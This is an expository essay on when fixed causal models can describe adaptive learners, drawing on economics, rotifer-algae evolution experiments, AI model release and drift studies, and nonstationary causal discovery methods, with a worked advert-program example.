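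Sargent had earlier proposed an escape of this kind as one explanation for the fall in US inflation in the 1980s. In his account, policymakers change their minds because a particular sum of estimated coefficients changes when their policy does. Rudebusch estimated that sum in simulated economies under six policy rules, and within any one economy it varied by at most 0.18. This gives some reason to doubt Sargent's explanation of the fall in inflation, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of escapes.

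### Algae that evolve as fast as their predators multiply

Ecologists commonly give each species in a model fixed traits because they assume that evolution is much slower than changes in population size. Takehito Yoshida and colleagues tested this in 2003 by keeping rotifers, which are microscopic animals, and the green algae they eat in laboratory vessels with a steady supply of nutrients. Some vessels held algae descended from a single clone, with almost no genetic variety, and others held a mixture of clones. Algae that were better at avoiding being eaten were worse at competing for nutrients.

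With a single clone, the populations followed the textbook pattern of short cycles, with rotifers peaking about a quarter of a cycle after the algae. With several clones, the cycles were much longer and almost exactly out of phase, with rotifers most numerous when algae were scarcest. The researchers had predicted both patterns from a model that let the algae evolve.

The out-of-phase cycles arise because the algae's defences lag behind the number of rotifers. When rotifers are common, they eat the poorly defended algae, and the well-defended ones take over. The rotifers then starve and the algae recover, but most of the algae are still well defended, so the rotifers don't increase again until the poorly defended algae have outcompeted the well-defended ones.

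A fixed model that treats the algae's traits as constant fits the single-clone vessels but not the others. A model that assumes the algae are always fully adapted to the current number of rotifers would also fail there, because it would leave out the delay that produces the long cycles. Evolution and population change take about the same time here, so a model can't treat either as settled while the other is still changing.

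In 2007, Yoshida and colleagues reported an even more misleading case. In some vessels, rotifer numbers rose and fell in large cycles while the total number of algae stayed almost constant. The same happened in an experiment with bacteria and a virus that infects them, where researchers could track the bacteria's evolution. The team's mathematical analysis showed that this happens when defence evolves quickly and barely reduces the prey's ability to reproduce. As predators remove vulnerable prey, defended prey replace them almost one for one.

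A simple model shows how the cycle stays hidden. Let the total number of algae be constant, let s be the share that rotifers can eat, and let P be the number of rotifers:

s′ = s(1 − s)(c − aP)

P′ = P(gs − m)

Here c is the growth advantage of the edible algae when there are no rotifers, a is how heavily each rotifer grazes on them, g is how much rotifers gain from eating them, and m is the rotifers' death rate. Both s and P keep cycling, like the two programs in matching pennies, and over the long run s averages m/g and P averages c/a. But the total number of algae never changes, so its correlation with the number of rotifers is zero.

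An ecologist who recorded only totals could conclude that the rotifers don't depend on the algae, although the algae are their only food. This resembles the heating program's perfect adaptation, except that the composition of the algae keeps changing. The total number of algae would still meet Ånestrand's practical standard for convergence, so an observer has to apply the standard to whatever is adapting, and may not know what that is.

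### Which of these findings apply to other learners?

In both fields, adaptation is faster when the options differ more in payoff or growth rate. If edible algae grow faster than defended ones by d per day, their log-odds rise by d per day, so they need about 9.2/d days to go from 1% of the population to 99%. That is 18 days if d is 0.5, and five years if d is 0.005. Multiplicative weights follow the same equation. The slot-machine program would likewise learn four times as fast if the machines paid out 90% and 10% of the time.

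So a single learning time isn't enough to describe a learner. An observer who measures how long a learner takes to adapt to a mild disturbance will overestimate how long it takes to adapt to a severe one. Leeper and Zha's statistic also depends on the size of the change. If the monthly surprise doubles, people can notice it in a quarter of the time.

Other findings depend on how the learner gets its information. Lucas expects some immediate jumps because the public can respond to a new tax law before paying any tax under it. Algae and the slot-machine program respond only to what has already happened to them. Modest interventions are also hard to define for a learner that keeps no record of normal variation, such as the slot-machine program. Escapes like the government's can occur only when the learner's choices determine what data it sees and its model of the world is wrong, so they wouldn't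 occur in a program that only tracks the payout rate of one machine.

The algae show that populations that otherwise look alike can differ in their capacity to adapt. Selection can act quickly on existing variation, but a single clone cannot adapt until useful mutations arise. Until then, it behaves like the slot-machine program with its updates switched off.

The laboratory experiments are the stronger evidence that adaptation itself changed a system's behaviour, because the researchers varied the algae's ability to evolve and kept the rest of the setup the same. But the experiments used fast-breeding organisms with a known trade-off between defence and growth, so the results don't show how often evolution keeps pace with population change in the wild. The economic evidence comes from the kind of system people want to forecast, but it rests largely on one policy change, made while much else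 in the economy was also changing.

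## How fast do trained AI systems and their surroundings change?

A phone company's customer-service assistant, which runs on a language model, can start giving different answers for at least four reasons. The model's developer may replace the model. The assistant may learn something from the current conversation, or read notes it stored after earlier ones. The company may also rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect it to a new tool. These changes happen at very different speeds, so anyone building a fixed causal model of the assistant has to specify which of them count as changes of policy.

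### Changes that leave the weights alone

A language model's weights are the numbers its developer adjusts during training. In most products, these weights stay constant while people use the model, so the model can adapt only to what it receives as input.

New instructions and safeguards take effect at the next request, with no learning time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos instead. An organisation that gets access has a system with a different policy for some requests, without any retraining.

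A policy that stays constant between edits to the instructions and jumps at each edit describes this well. The company's decisions affect the policy, but the customers' behaviour doesn't, unless someone at the company reads the conversations and edits the instructions in response. The learning time is then the time that person takes to react. It can also be negative, because a company that plans to raise its prices on 1 January can change the instructions the night before.

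Adaptation within a task can take only a few steps. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that a robot's planner can use to choose actions. It must cope with sudden changes, such as when a robot arm picks up an object of unknown weight. Its trained networks stay fixed, while prediction errors change two small sets of numbers, a fast state and a slow state. The fast state loses 20% of its value at every step, while the slow state doesn't decay. After a brief knock, the fast state is halfway back to zero in about three steps and almost 90% of the way back in ten. If the arm is holding something heavy, the errors persist and the slow state accumulates a lasting correction. In simulation, this design had 16% to 34% less prediction error than the best of the alternatives.

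But both states reset to zero before each new context, the stretch of recent observations that the predictor uses. The robot then has to work out the weight of a heavy object again, even if it has picked up the same object many times. A model with a re-learned policy fits after the first few steps of a context, while a model with a constant policy fits from one context to the next, because the robot starts each context with the same states.

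Stored memory could carry learning across that gap. How long the learning takes depends on how often people use the system. If the assistant needs five conversations to learn what a customer prefers, that takes less than a week with daily contact and a year with quarterly contact.

AI systems don't always learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve when they repeatedly play the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they did. This is one game, and newer models may do better. Until someone measures an improvement, a constant policy is a better default than adding an arrow from past results to the policy just because a product has a memory feature.

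### How often do developers replace the model?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language models' capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

This isn't how long a model lasts in a product, because the phone company's assistant doesn't change when a rival developer overtakes the one it buys from. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress is worth about 2 points, while the range around the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, runs from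 158 to 170.

Release dates within one product line are more relevant. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and May 2026, at intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days (74 on average). Claude Fable has been upgraded at a similar pace, twice between 9 June and 9 November 2026.

Epoch AI's count ends in June, but releases have stayed frequent since. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which also benchmarks models, said Google was still speeding up its releases. Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. A company might switch for the price alone, and a capability index wouldn't show whether the new model treats the company's customers the same way.

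A model can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI's data include a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which first came out that May, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash from April, June and September 2025. So a company that wants a constant policy has to check which version it is using.

Over a period much shorter than ten weeks, then, a model with constant weights should describe the assistant well. Over several years, a re-learned policy may not fit, even though developers can train each new AI model on more recent data. The slot-machine program relearns by the same rule every time, whereas developers keep changing how they train. Reasoning models, for example, have raised the top score more than twice as fast as models without reasoning, which raised it by 6 points a year. A temporally abstracted model predicts what the *same* learning process would produce in a new environment. If developers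 have abandoned that process, the prediction can be wrong even when the environment hasn't changed.

### How quickly does accuracy fall?

Early studies found that trained models often performed worse as they aged. In 2022, Vela and colleagues reported this for 91% of their combinations of model and dataset. In the same year, Yao and colleagues published the Wild-Time benchmark, which also showed large losses, including one of roughly 20% in classifying research papers.

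More recent results vary a lot by task. For *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many neural networks on all the data up to a cutoff date and tested them on every later period. The table shows the results for convolutional networks on the portraits, the recurrent networks whose performance fell most on the reviews, and typical networks on the papers. The average gap is roughly estimated as a third of the whole span, which is about the average distance from evenly spaced cutoffs to later test periods.

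| Task | Data | Average gap | Result on own period | Average change on later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a school portrait | 1905–2013 | 36 years | 93% correct | 14 points lower |
| Star rating, from a review | 2014–2023 | 3 years | Typical error of 0.83 stars | 0.08 stars higher |
| Subject, from a paper's title and abstract | 2000–2025 | 9 years | AUC of 97–98% | 3 points lower |

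(AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random paper from a subject above a random paper from outside it.)

A loss of 14 points over 36 years is less than half a point a year. If the decline were steady, a model with a constant policy could forecast the portrait classifier's accuracy well for several years. The loss on research papers is even smaller, but it may be an underestimate. Every network in the two text tasks processed its input with a pretrained language model, usually RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. A paper classifier with a cutoff of 2005 therefore used a model trained on much later text. A classifier actually built in 2005 would probably have lost more accuracy.

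On portraits and reviews, the networks that were most accurate on their own period also lost the most accuracy. The steadiest portrait classifier lost only 7 points, but its initial accuracy was just 69%. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the most accurate networks rely on details that separate the classes sharply in one period but stop doing so as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They didn't isolate which details were responsible, and the networks also differed in size.

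*Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that makes the same explanation plausible. A network is trained to detect vehicles in traffic camera pictures. Most of the pictures with vehicles were taken in daytime, so the network learns to rely on the lighting. If more people start driving at night, its accuracy will fall, even though vehicles look the same. A network that had learned to recognise the vehicles themselves would stay accurate.

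He et al. therefore use a causal model that separates the causes of the correct label from features that are only correlated with it. Some of the causes stay constant and others change over time, and the rule that connects them to the label can also drift. This means drift time depends on the learner as well as the environment. Two learners in the same environment can face different drift times because they rely on different features of it.

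### Is the model out of date, or is the task harder?

A falling score doesn't prove that a model needs retraining, because the task may have become harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by calculating

g = accuracy of the old model / accuracy of a model trained on the new period

This ratio, g, compares our two fixed models. It divides what the system achieves with a constant policy by what it would achieve with a re-learned one. If g is close to 1, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy can use either model.

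On school portraits from 1930 to 2013, the average ratio of an older model's accuracy to a newly trained model's was between 96% and 98% for all seven training methods tested. Around 1970, one method's accuracy was about 99% on portraits from the same year and 77% on those from later years. The ratio was about 90%, so newly trained models must have scored about 86% on the later years. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 came from portraits becoming harder to classify and about 9 from the model being out of date.

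The averages hide some periods of low accuracy. At their worst, three of the seven methods kept only about 73% of a newly trained model's accuracy, and another kept 61%.

Keeping a model accurate was harder with satellite images, where the task was to identify what a place is used for, such as an airport or a hospital. A network updated with each year's images kept about 76% of a newly trained model's accuracy over the following years. Iovine and colleagues report that it remained reliable for about five years, but they count a model as reliable until it loses 40% of the accuracy it could have had. An operator who could accept only a 10% loss would have to retrain sooner.

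They also report that drift became statistically evident after an average of 6.4 years. This number mostly reflects the length of the test, which looked six years ahead. They recorded a 7 whenever they found no drift, as happened for eight of the ten starting years. The result is better read as a failure to detect drift in most cases than as a limit of about six years.

All of these datasets are archives, so they can't show how people react to a model's predictions.

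### How often is it worth retraining?

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats retraining as a trade-off between keeping a model reliable and limiting the cost of intervening. It is mainly about credit, fraud detection and healthcare, where unstable accuracy can matter as much as lower average accuracy.

We can use a simple version of this trade-off to ask whether operators have a reason to keep learning much faster than drift. Suppose each retraining costs c, and the daily cost of being out of date rises by s for every day since the last one. An operator who retrains every T days pays an average of

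sT/2 + c/T

per day. This is lowest when T = √(2c/s). If c is 50 and s is 1, the operator should retrain every 10 days.

If the surroundings change four times as fast (s = 4), the best interval falls only to 5 days. The drift time is a quarter of what it was and the learning time is half, so the ratio of learning time to drift time doubles. Operators who minimise their costs will therefore let their systems get further out of date when the surroundings change faster, and their own interests don't guarantee the separation of timescales that a fixed model needs.

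### Can an old network still learn?

A network's ability to learn new things, called plasticity, can decline as it trains, though we have so far assumed that it stays constant. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues tested this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. In one setting, the network reached 89% accuracy on an early task with standard training but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a network that can learn only linear relationships. They tested the network on the task it had just been learning, so forgetting doesn't explain the decline.

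In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. By the end, it was about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

If plasticity falls, a model that assumes full re-adaptation after each change becomes less accurate as the network trains on more tasks. In the first experiment, such a model would have been right early on but would have overestimated accuracy by 12 points by the 2,000th task, when the network was making twice as many errors as at the start. The model would still pass the graph test, since the network kept adapting to each new task.

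Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity in their tests by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. Training a new network each time, as Holzinger and Colletti did at every cutoff, also avoids the problem but takes more computation as data accumulate. Zhang and colleagues' robot predictor can't lose plasticity because it starts afresh in every context.

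It isn't clear how soon loss of plasticity would affect an ordinary product. In Iovine and colleagues' tests, a network that they kept updating did about as well on the current year as networks trained separately for each year (95.4% against 94.7% for portraits, and 32.5% against 31.9% for satellite images). Decades of portraits caused no visible loss, although an average over all years could hide a decline near the end. One likely reason is that each year's portraits resemble the previous year's, whereas each of Dohare and colleagues' tasks involved a new pair of objects. The number of large changes a network has been through may matter more than the number of updates.

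Protecting old knowledge may be a more immediate threat to learning. Iovine and colleagues also tested A-GEM, a method that restricts each update so that it doesn't undo earlier learning. On satellite images from the current year, it reached 16.2% accuracy, half that of the network they updated without restrictions. On portraits it reached 90.4%, so how much the restriction hinders learning seems to depend heavily on the task.

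### A recommender that retrains every night

A fixed model with a re-learned policy needs timescales that satisfy state relaxation ≪ learning ≪ use ≪ drift. For a video recommender that retrains every night on the last 30 days of data, the average age of the data, about 15 days, is a better estimate of the learning time than the one day between retrainings. On the morning after a lasting change in tastes, only a thirtieth of the data reflect the change, and the old data take 30 days to disappear.

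By the earlier rule of thumb, each error stays near 10% only if users' behaviour settles within a day and a half, the fixed model stays in use for 150 days, and tastes last for 1,500 days, or about four years.

Some of what a recommender relies on may change slowly enough for a fixed causal model to be useful. Holzinger and Colletti found that the typical error in predicting ratings from reviews grew by only about a tenth over roughly three years. The popularity of individual videos presumably changes much faster.

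The requirement that users settle within a day and a half looks harder to meet. In the video-platform experiment by Luo and colleagues, the effects of an eight-day campaign lasted at least six weeks. If this was because users had formed new habits, they settle more slowly than our recommender learns, when they need to settle faster. If it was instead because the platform recommender's estimates about its users had stayed changed, then a system can take at least six weeks to relearn, however often it retrains. At that speed, the fixed model would have to stay in use for more than a year, and tastes would have to last for over eleven years.

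Even 150 days is a long time for the recommender itself to stay the same. If it uses a language model that is replaced as often as Claude Opus, the model will be replaced about twice in that time.

A model that assumes a constant policy is more accurate at first. Suppose users' tastes change permanently overnight, and the recommender's policy shifts in proportion to the share of new data. Over the first six days, the policy will on average have moved only about 10% of the way to its new setting, so the constant-policy model is nearly right. A model that assumes the policy has already been re-learned is equally close only if we average over 150 days. Neither model is suitable for forecasting the results of a month-long trial, because over those 30 days the policy is on average halfway between its old and new settings.

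## How can the assumption be tested, and what can replace it?

Some of the recommender's timescales in the last section were guesses. Someone who can experiment on a learning system can measure its timescales and then check whether a fixed model predicts what the system does.

### A test in four steps

Suppose a firm runs a website in each of 40 towns. On each site, a separate program chooses advert A or advert B for every visitor and learns from what the adverts earn. The firm also shows a few visitors a randomly chosen advert, so it knows what both adverts earn even if a program rarely picks one of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

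1. **Disturb the state and time its recovery.** The firm pauses the programs' updates and sends out a promotional email. This brings 800 extra visitors on the first day, 300 on the second and 110 on the third, so the relaxation time is about one day.
2. **Change a mechanism and time the policy's response.** In 20 towns, the firm credits the program with an extra cent whenever it shows B. Compared with the other towns, the share of visitors who see A falls by 2 points after one day, 8 after five, 13 after ten and 19 after thirty, and it levels off at 20. The learning time is about ten days. The firm then removes the credit and lets the programs recover.
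3. **Estimate drift by comparing periods.** A's advantage over B shrinks from 1.5 cents per visitor to 1 cent over a 90-day quarter, and it shrank as fast in earlier quarters. Since one cent moves the share by 20 points, a change of 5 cents would move it across its whole range. At this rate that takes 900 days, which is the drift time.
4. **Fit the fixed model on one period and score its predictions of interventions in the next.** In the quarter just ended, the programs in the unchanged towns showed A to 76% of visitors on average. At the start of the next quarter, the firm adds a cent to A's reward in 20 randomly chosen towns. The fixed model predicts a share of 76% in the unchanged towns and 96% in the others.

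If the firm uses each model for a quarter, the four times are 1, 10, 90 and 900 days, so by the earlier rule of thumb each error should be near 10%. Over the next quarter, the share averages 66% in the unchanged towns and 84% in the others. The model's forecasts are 10 and 12 points too high, but its estimate of the extra cent's effect is off by only 2 points, because drift lowers the share by similar amounts in both groups. If the firm had measured the adverts' earnings again at the start of the quarter, the forecasts would have been 71% and 91%.

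The score also depends on how long after the change the firm measures the effect.

| Days after the change | Average effect on A's share | Constant-policy prediction | Re-learned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 points | 0 | 20 |
| 1–30 | 14 points | 0 | 20 |
| 1–90 | 18 points | 0 | 20 |

The firm should choose the period, the interventions and the acceptable error before it sees the results. It should repeat the second step with larger and smaller changes, in both directions. Many learners respond faster to large changes, and some, like the slot-machine program stuck on the worse machine, hardly respond to gradual ones. In the third step, the firm should allow for sampling error, which makes two periods look different even when nothing has drifted. Comparing periods further apart shows the kind of drift. Over nine quarters, a steady trend moves nine times as far as in one quarter,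 but a random walk typically moves only three times as far.

### Stopping the experiment too early

Suppose the firm had tried the second step in just one town. Each town's share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, so an analyst decides to draw an arrow from payoff to policy only if the share in the changed town is at least 6 points below the average of the unchanged towns.

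After one day, the expected fall is 2 points, and the analyst has a 9% chance of finding the arrow. The chance rises to 42% after three days and 99% after ten. An analyst who stops after one day will therefore usually conclude that the program doesn't adapt to its payoffs, although it adapts every day.

Using more towns helps because random variation mostly averages out. With 20 changed and 20 unchanged towns, two days are nearly always enough. But no number of towns would help if the programs retrained only once a month and the experiment ended before they retrained. A careful analyst would report "no response within three days" instead of "no arrow".

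### Learning from changes that nobody planned

People who can't experiment may still have records of a time when something changed. Tian and Pearl (2001), in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, use such changes as evidence about the causal graph. Most methods for inferring causal graphs instead assume that the system stayed the same throughout, and treat change as a nuisance.

Their method relies on sudden changes, such as a strike or a tax reform, that alter one mechanism and leave the rest alone. Such a change can shift only the distributions of variables downstream of it. Suppose that when the mechanism for X changes, the distributions of Z, W and Q shift too, but Y's doesn't. When the mechanism for Y changes, Z and W shift, but X and Q don't. Then Z and W are downstream of both X and Y, while Q is downstream of X only. The order of Z and W remains unknown, because they always shift together.

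These conclusions depend on the assumption that every downstream variable shifts, which Tian and Pearl call influentiality. A good learner can violate this assumption. The heating program from the earlier section does so by keeping the room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. Without influentiality, a shift is still evidence of a causal path, but we can't conclude anything from the absence of a shift.

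Even with perfect data, these shifts can't show whether X affects Y directly if X also affects Y through Z. Tian and Pearl therefore combine the shifts with the usual tests of which variables are independent. An analyst who doesn't know which mechanism changed can sometimes use the pattern of shifts to narrow it down to a small group of variables.

They tested the method on data simulated from a known network. With ten small changes and 500 samples before and after each, 13% of its claims about causal order were wrong. With 5,000 samples, the error rate fell to 3%. Across all settings, 19% to 32% of its claims that no causal path connects two variables were wrong, mostly because the statistical test had missed a shift. As in the experiment that stopped too early, the method was more likely to miss a real effect than to report a false one.

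### When several mechanisms change together

A learner creates a further problem for this method. When the firm adds a cent to an advert's reward, the payoff mechanism changes at once, which causes a second mechanism, the policy, to change over the following weeks.

*Discovery and Visualization of Nonstationary Causal Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) allows many mechanisms to change, including in related ways, and shows that ignoring related changes produces false links. For example, toy and coat sales both rise in December, although neither affects the other. The two are correlated across a whole year's records, but may not be among days at the same time of year.

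Their solution is to add time to the graph as if it were another variable:

1. Link every pair of variables, and link every variable to time.
2. Remove a variable's link to time if the variable no longer depends on time once we know the values of some of the others. The variables that keep this link have changing mechanisms.
3. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent once we know some of the others, with or without the time.
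4. Use the changes to work out the directions of the remaining links.

The last step determines which of two neighbouring variables causes the other. Suppose X has a changing mechanism and Y doesn't. If Y depends on time only through X, then X causes Y. If Y is independent of time but becomes dependent on it once we take X into account, then Y causes X. When both mechanisms change, Zhang and colleagues assume that the distribution of the cause and the rule for the effect change independently of each other. They calculate how strongly these changes are related in each direction and choose the direction with the weaker relation. They call this a heuristic, and only conjecture that it still works when the changes have a common source, provided that source isn't too strong.

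The method also assumes that the graph has no loops, that arrows never reverse, and that any hidden common causes vary smoothly with time. It treats observations as independent once their date is taken into account, so it doesn't cover delayed effects.

Zhang and colleagues applied it to ten days of brain scans from one person, covering six regions. They counted a link as false if anatomists know of no physical connection between the two regions. The share of false links fell from 63% with the standard method to 17% once they included time. They couldn't check how many real links the method missed. In records of Wi-Fi signals from three periods, only 8 of 67 measurements had changing mechanisms, so a fixed model might have worked for the rest.

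In the advert example, the method could show that both the payoffs and the policy had changed, and avoid inferring false links between variables that depend on them. But it represents related changes as effects of a hidden common cause, so it wouldn't show that the policy changed *because* the payoffs did. To show that, we need to know which changed first, or run the experiment.

### Refitting or switching between models

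If a system fails the test, the simplest replacement is a fixed model that the user keeps refitting to recent data. The refitted model captures the system's current behaviour and can forecast well, as the economic forecasting models that Lucas criticised did. But it doesn't show how the policy would respond to a change of mechanism unless the data include such changes.

A short window makes the estimates noisy, while a long one makes them out of date. If the firm's daily measurements of A's advantage have an error of 0.5 cents, the best window is about 25 days, with a typical error of 0.12 cents, compared with 0.19 cents for 7 days and 0.26 cents for 90 days. Inferring a whole graph from each window is harder, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can miss real links because it requires many statistical tests on little data.

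If a system alternates between a few patterns of behavior, we can fit a model to each and reuse it when that pattern returns. But each model needs its own data. If a model takes 500 observations to fit and its pattern occurs 5% of the time, we need to observe the system about 10,000 times to fit that model.

Identifying causal patterns is harder still when nobody has recorded which pattern was present. In *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2025) mixed data from one to four linear rules connecting two variables, with 500 points per rule, and tried to recover the number of rules. When all rules were equally common, their method found the correct number in 81 of 100 datasets with one rule, 54 with two, 22 with three and 7 with four. With four rules, it gave no answer for 92 datasets. They leave graphs with more than two variables to future work.

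### Graphs that depend on the state

Often something in the system determines which arrows are present. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. We can then use one model with a different graph for each state, instead of a collection of unrelated models.

In *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time-Series*, Balsells Rodas, Tu and Kjellström (2021) call such a system conditionally stationary, because its rules change only when the state does. They simulated balls joined by one-way springs, with a different set of springs in each state, and trained a network to identify which springs were present. The network was right 99.7% of the time with one state, 95.8% with three and 74.9% with eight, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for states the network could observe. They consider the problem ill-defined if the state can't be worked out from the data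 at all.

In a harder version, a ball's state switched whenever it hit a wall. The state-dependent method identified 79% of the springs correctly, compared with 69% for an older method that assumes a single graph. Yet the two predicted the balls' movements almost equally well, so a user who checked only the forecasts would have had little reason to prefer the more accurate graph.

Willig and colleagues also model how the system moves between states. Their *meta-causal state* lists the type of each arrow as well as whether it exists. In a game of tag, each player's position affects the other's throughout, but the arrows change type when the chaser becomes the chased. In another example, stress fades if it starts below a threshold and reinforces itself if it starts above, although the equation never changes. The slot-machine program with two stable states is similar.

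An agent can also look for the states itself. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is rewarded for intervening where it is least sure which arrows exist. To identify a graph fully, the agent must intervene on exactly one end of every arrow, in every state. The proof also assumes that a single graph fitted to data from several states would contain every arrow from all of them.

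In one simulated task with unfamiliar, noisy conditions, Zhao and colleagues' model predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for the best rival. But the margins were ±14 and ±10 points over eight runs, so the advantage is uncertain. Allowing for too few states made the results markedly worse, while allowing for too many did little harm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that interventions cost money and that an agent can't reach some states.

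They also argue that a mechanism often appears to drift only because the model leaves out relevant variables. This affects the third step of the firm's test. If A's advantage shrank because more visitors were using phones, for example, how each kind of visitor responds might not have changed. A model that included the type of device could then stay fixed even though the firm's simpler model drifts.

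### Do real graphs switch between a few states?

Many of these methods assume that graphs rarely change and are sparse, meaning that most variables don't directly affect most others. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked both assumptions in *Dynamic Sparsity*, using eight simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a standard collection. The simulator's equations let them calculate at each step whether a tiny change in one variable would affect another at the next step.

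In four of the tasks, every possible arrow between state variables was present at some point. In the other four, between 5% and 19% of these arrows never appeared. The robot's actions could affect every state variable at some point in every task.

However, many arrows were present only some of the time. In a task where a robotic finger turns an object, half of the possible arrows were missing when the finger wasn't touching the object, but all were present when it was pushing. Arrows usually stayed present or absent for several steps and then changed together, for example when contact began or ended.

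This supports using graphs that switch with the state rather than one sparse graph throughout. It also shows that a graph can change many times within seconds without any drift in the environment, since the simulator's equations never change. But Pandaram and colleagues studied only eight tasks, with data from trained robots, and their results concern physical contact, which naturally switches on and off. A learner's policy often changes gradually. With the extra cent, for example, the average share of visitors who see A rises from 71% to about 87%, and no small set of states describes that gradual rise well.

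We also can't expect to find the switching graph just by training a network to predict the next state. When Pandaram and colleagues tried this with a simple network, the network's graph left out far fewer arrows than the simulator's, even after they added the correct answers to its training.

### Keeping every step

The most complete replacement is the step-by-step network with update edges. It includes the learning process, so it covers the period of partial adaptation that both fixed models leave out.

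Records of a program's behaviour can be useless for estimating how it learns. Once the slot-machine program has settled, it spends only about one play in two billion at an even split between the machines, so its records would almost never include examples of it learning from there. A modeller would have to restart the program many times or read its code.

If we know the general form of the learning rule, though, we may need very little data. The step-by-step model of the advert programs has only one more number than the fixed model, the speed of adaptation. Each day, a program covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its target. With that number, we can calculate the average effects of 5, 14 and 18 points in the table above. The results match exactly because we used this rule to invent the data. A firm could estimate the speed of adaptation from the second step of the test, so it might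 try adding that to its fixed model before trying anything more elaborate.

### Measuring the error of a simpler model

When we have a detailed model, we can use causal abstraction to decide whether a simpler one is good enough. The definition Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017 requires a way to translate the detailed model's variables into the simple model's and to match their interventions. We can then intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or make the matching intervention in the simple model. The simple model is an exact abstraction if both methods give the same result for every intervention we allow.

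Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened this definition in 2019 so that a modeller can't hide a mismatch by choosing convenient probabilities or a convenient list of interventions.

Few fixed models of learners will be exact, but we can measure how far apart the two routes end up:

error = the largest value, over all allowed interventions i, of |detailed(i) − simple(i)|

Here, detailed(i) is the detailed model's result after translation. To compare whole distributions instead of averages, we can replace the difference with the distance between distributions that we used earlier.

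For the adverts, the translation turns a daily record into A's average share over some period. The table gives the error of the fixed model with remeasured earnings.

| Period | Error with no change | Error with an extra cent for A | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 days | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Whole quarter | 5 points | 7 points | 7 points |

Once we allow the extra cent, the model is worse over the first five days than over the quarter, even though it would look almost perfect over those five days if we allowed no interventions.

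*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also uses causal abstraction as a graded measure, to assess how far a group acts as a single agent under different voting rules. A graded measure offers an answer to Ånestrand's worry that any limit on how much a policy may vary is arbitrary. The firm can set the limit by asking how large an error would change its decision. If it would buy the same advertising space whether A's share was 84% or 91%, the fixed model is good enough for that purchase.
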